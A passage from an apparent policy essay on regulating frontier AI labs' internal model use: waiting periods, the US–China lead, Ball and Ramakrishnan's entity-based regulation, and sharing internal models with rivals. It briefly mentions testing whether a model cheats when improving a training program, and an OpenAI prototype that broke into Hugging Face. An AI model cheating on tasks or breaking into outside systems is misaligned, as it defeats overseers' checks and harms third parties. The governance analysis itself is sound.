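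A rule for internal use also has to distinguish testing a model from using it. Some of the best evidence about Mythos Preview's safety came from ordinary work, which a complete ban on internal use would have prevented. Anthropic's 14-day rule avoids this problem by allowing safety and security work. But if a safety team asks a new model to improve a training program to see whether the model cheats, the company gets a test result and perhaps a better training program.

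Dean and Larsen accept that they can't define capabilities work precisely, but they think this doesn't matter much as long as companies can't use exempt work to make large gains in capability. For the safety team's test, a regulator could allow the experiment but make the company discard the improved program until the wait ended. This would be hard to enforce if the researchers had already learned how the improvement worked.

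### Foreign competition and government power

Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 60-to-90-day waiting period delayed full automation of AI research by two months and Chinese developers didn't slow down, it would use up roughly 17 to 33 percent of that lead. The delay of 3.5 to 5 months to white-collar automation would use up roughly 30 to 80 percent.

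The loss could be smaller if Chinese developers depend on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to steal or learn from. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, this advantage lets American companies run more AI researchers and experiments at once. Parrack therefore thinks the United States might lose little overall from a slowdown, though the argument would be weaker if China pooled its computing power or export controls failed.

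Lifland doubts that any purely American rule, including a 90-day waiting period, can make the risk very small, because that would take many years of slower progress and the US lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time, then try to negotiate an international agreement.

Giving officials power over internal use would also let them interfere with a company's research, not just its sales. Sexton thinks the June directive against Anthropic shows how easily personal relationships can influence such decisions, and asks whether the administration wanted to punish the company after it fell out with the Department of War. A future administration with the power to block models could use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

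Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that this would avoid disputes, because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but he would rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own work. A fixed waiting period would give officials less discretion than a general power to block models, but they would still decide which improvements were significant, and under Amodei's plan an agency could extend the wait.

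### Regulating the whole developer

Many of these difficulties come from having to decide when a new model exists and when its use begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation on the company. In their example, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to spend that much in the current one.

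Every covered company would report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous behavior in any model it was training, storing or using. Between regular reports, it would also report any major decision likely to increase capability substantially or create a serious new risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new way of combining old models. The same rule would cover internal and public models, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by postponing a release.

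Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. An internal model is like the financial product, because its risk depends partly on the company's security, its staff and the other systems the model can reach. For instance, a company that used an ordinary model to trade on financial markets might create risks that testing the model alone wouldn't reveal.

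They also argue that thresholds based on training computation miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little computation to meet the usual threshold. A spending threshold would avoid this problem. Unlike the states' revenue thresholds, it could also cover a company with no product to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, if the company spent enough.

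A company might split itself into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think officials could easily spot this, since few companies work at the frontier, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may eventually spread to companies with much smaller budgets. Other rules would then be necessary, though they think the largest developers would still need special attention.

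Their plan specifies whom to regulate but not how strictly. The rules could range from regular reports to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A company that only had to report could still use a model internally for months before release, so a legislature that wanted to limit internal use would have to add a waiting period or a power to intervene. Embedded evaluators would fit the plan well because they examine the whole company. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the Trump administration and later OpenAI, whose own plan puts its main check at release.

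### Giving rivals access to internal models

A more radical proposal would let companies use a new model internally immediately but require them to offer it to researchers at other AI companies at the same time. If Anthropic built a model that was excellent at AI research, Google DeepMind could use it too, perhaps with better scientific data of its own, so Anthropic would gain less from having built it. Each company would have less reason to race to automate research, since its competitors would share the benefits.

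Under such a rule, a review queue would give no company exclusive research time, because rivals would already have the model. Their safety teams could also test it. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was available to only a few OpenAI staff, and researchers elsewhere might have noticed its faults sooner. The public would still have to wait for a release, so the rule would do little to narrow the internal-public gap.

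Sharing would probably speed up AI progress at first by helping weaker companies catch up. More people would also have access to a model whose safeguards might be unfinished, and thieves would have more accounts to target. Officials would have to decide which companies qualified and prevent developers from charging excessive prices or giving competitors a weaker version. If only American companies had to share, Chinese developers could keep their internal models private.
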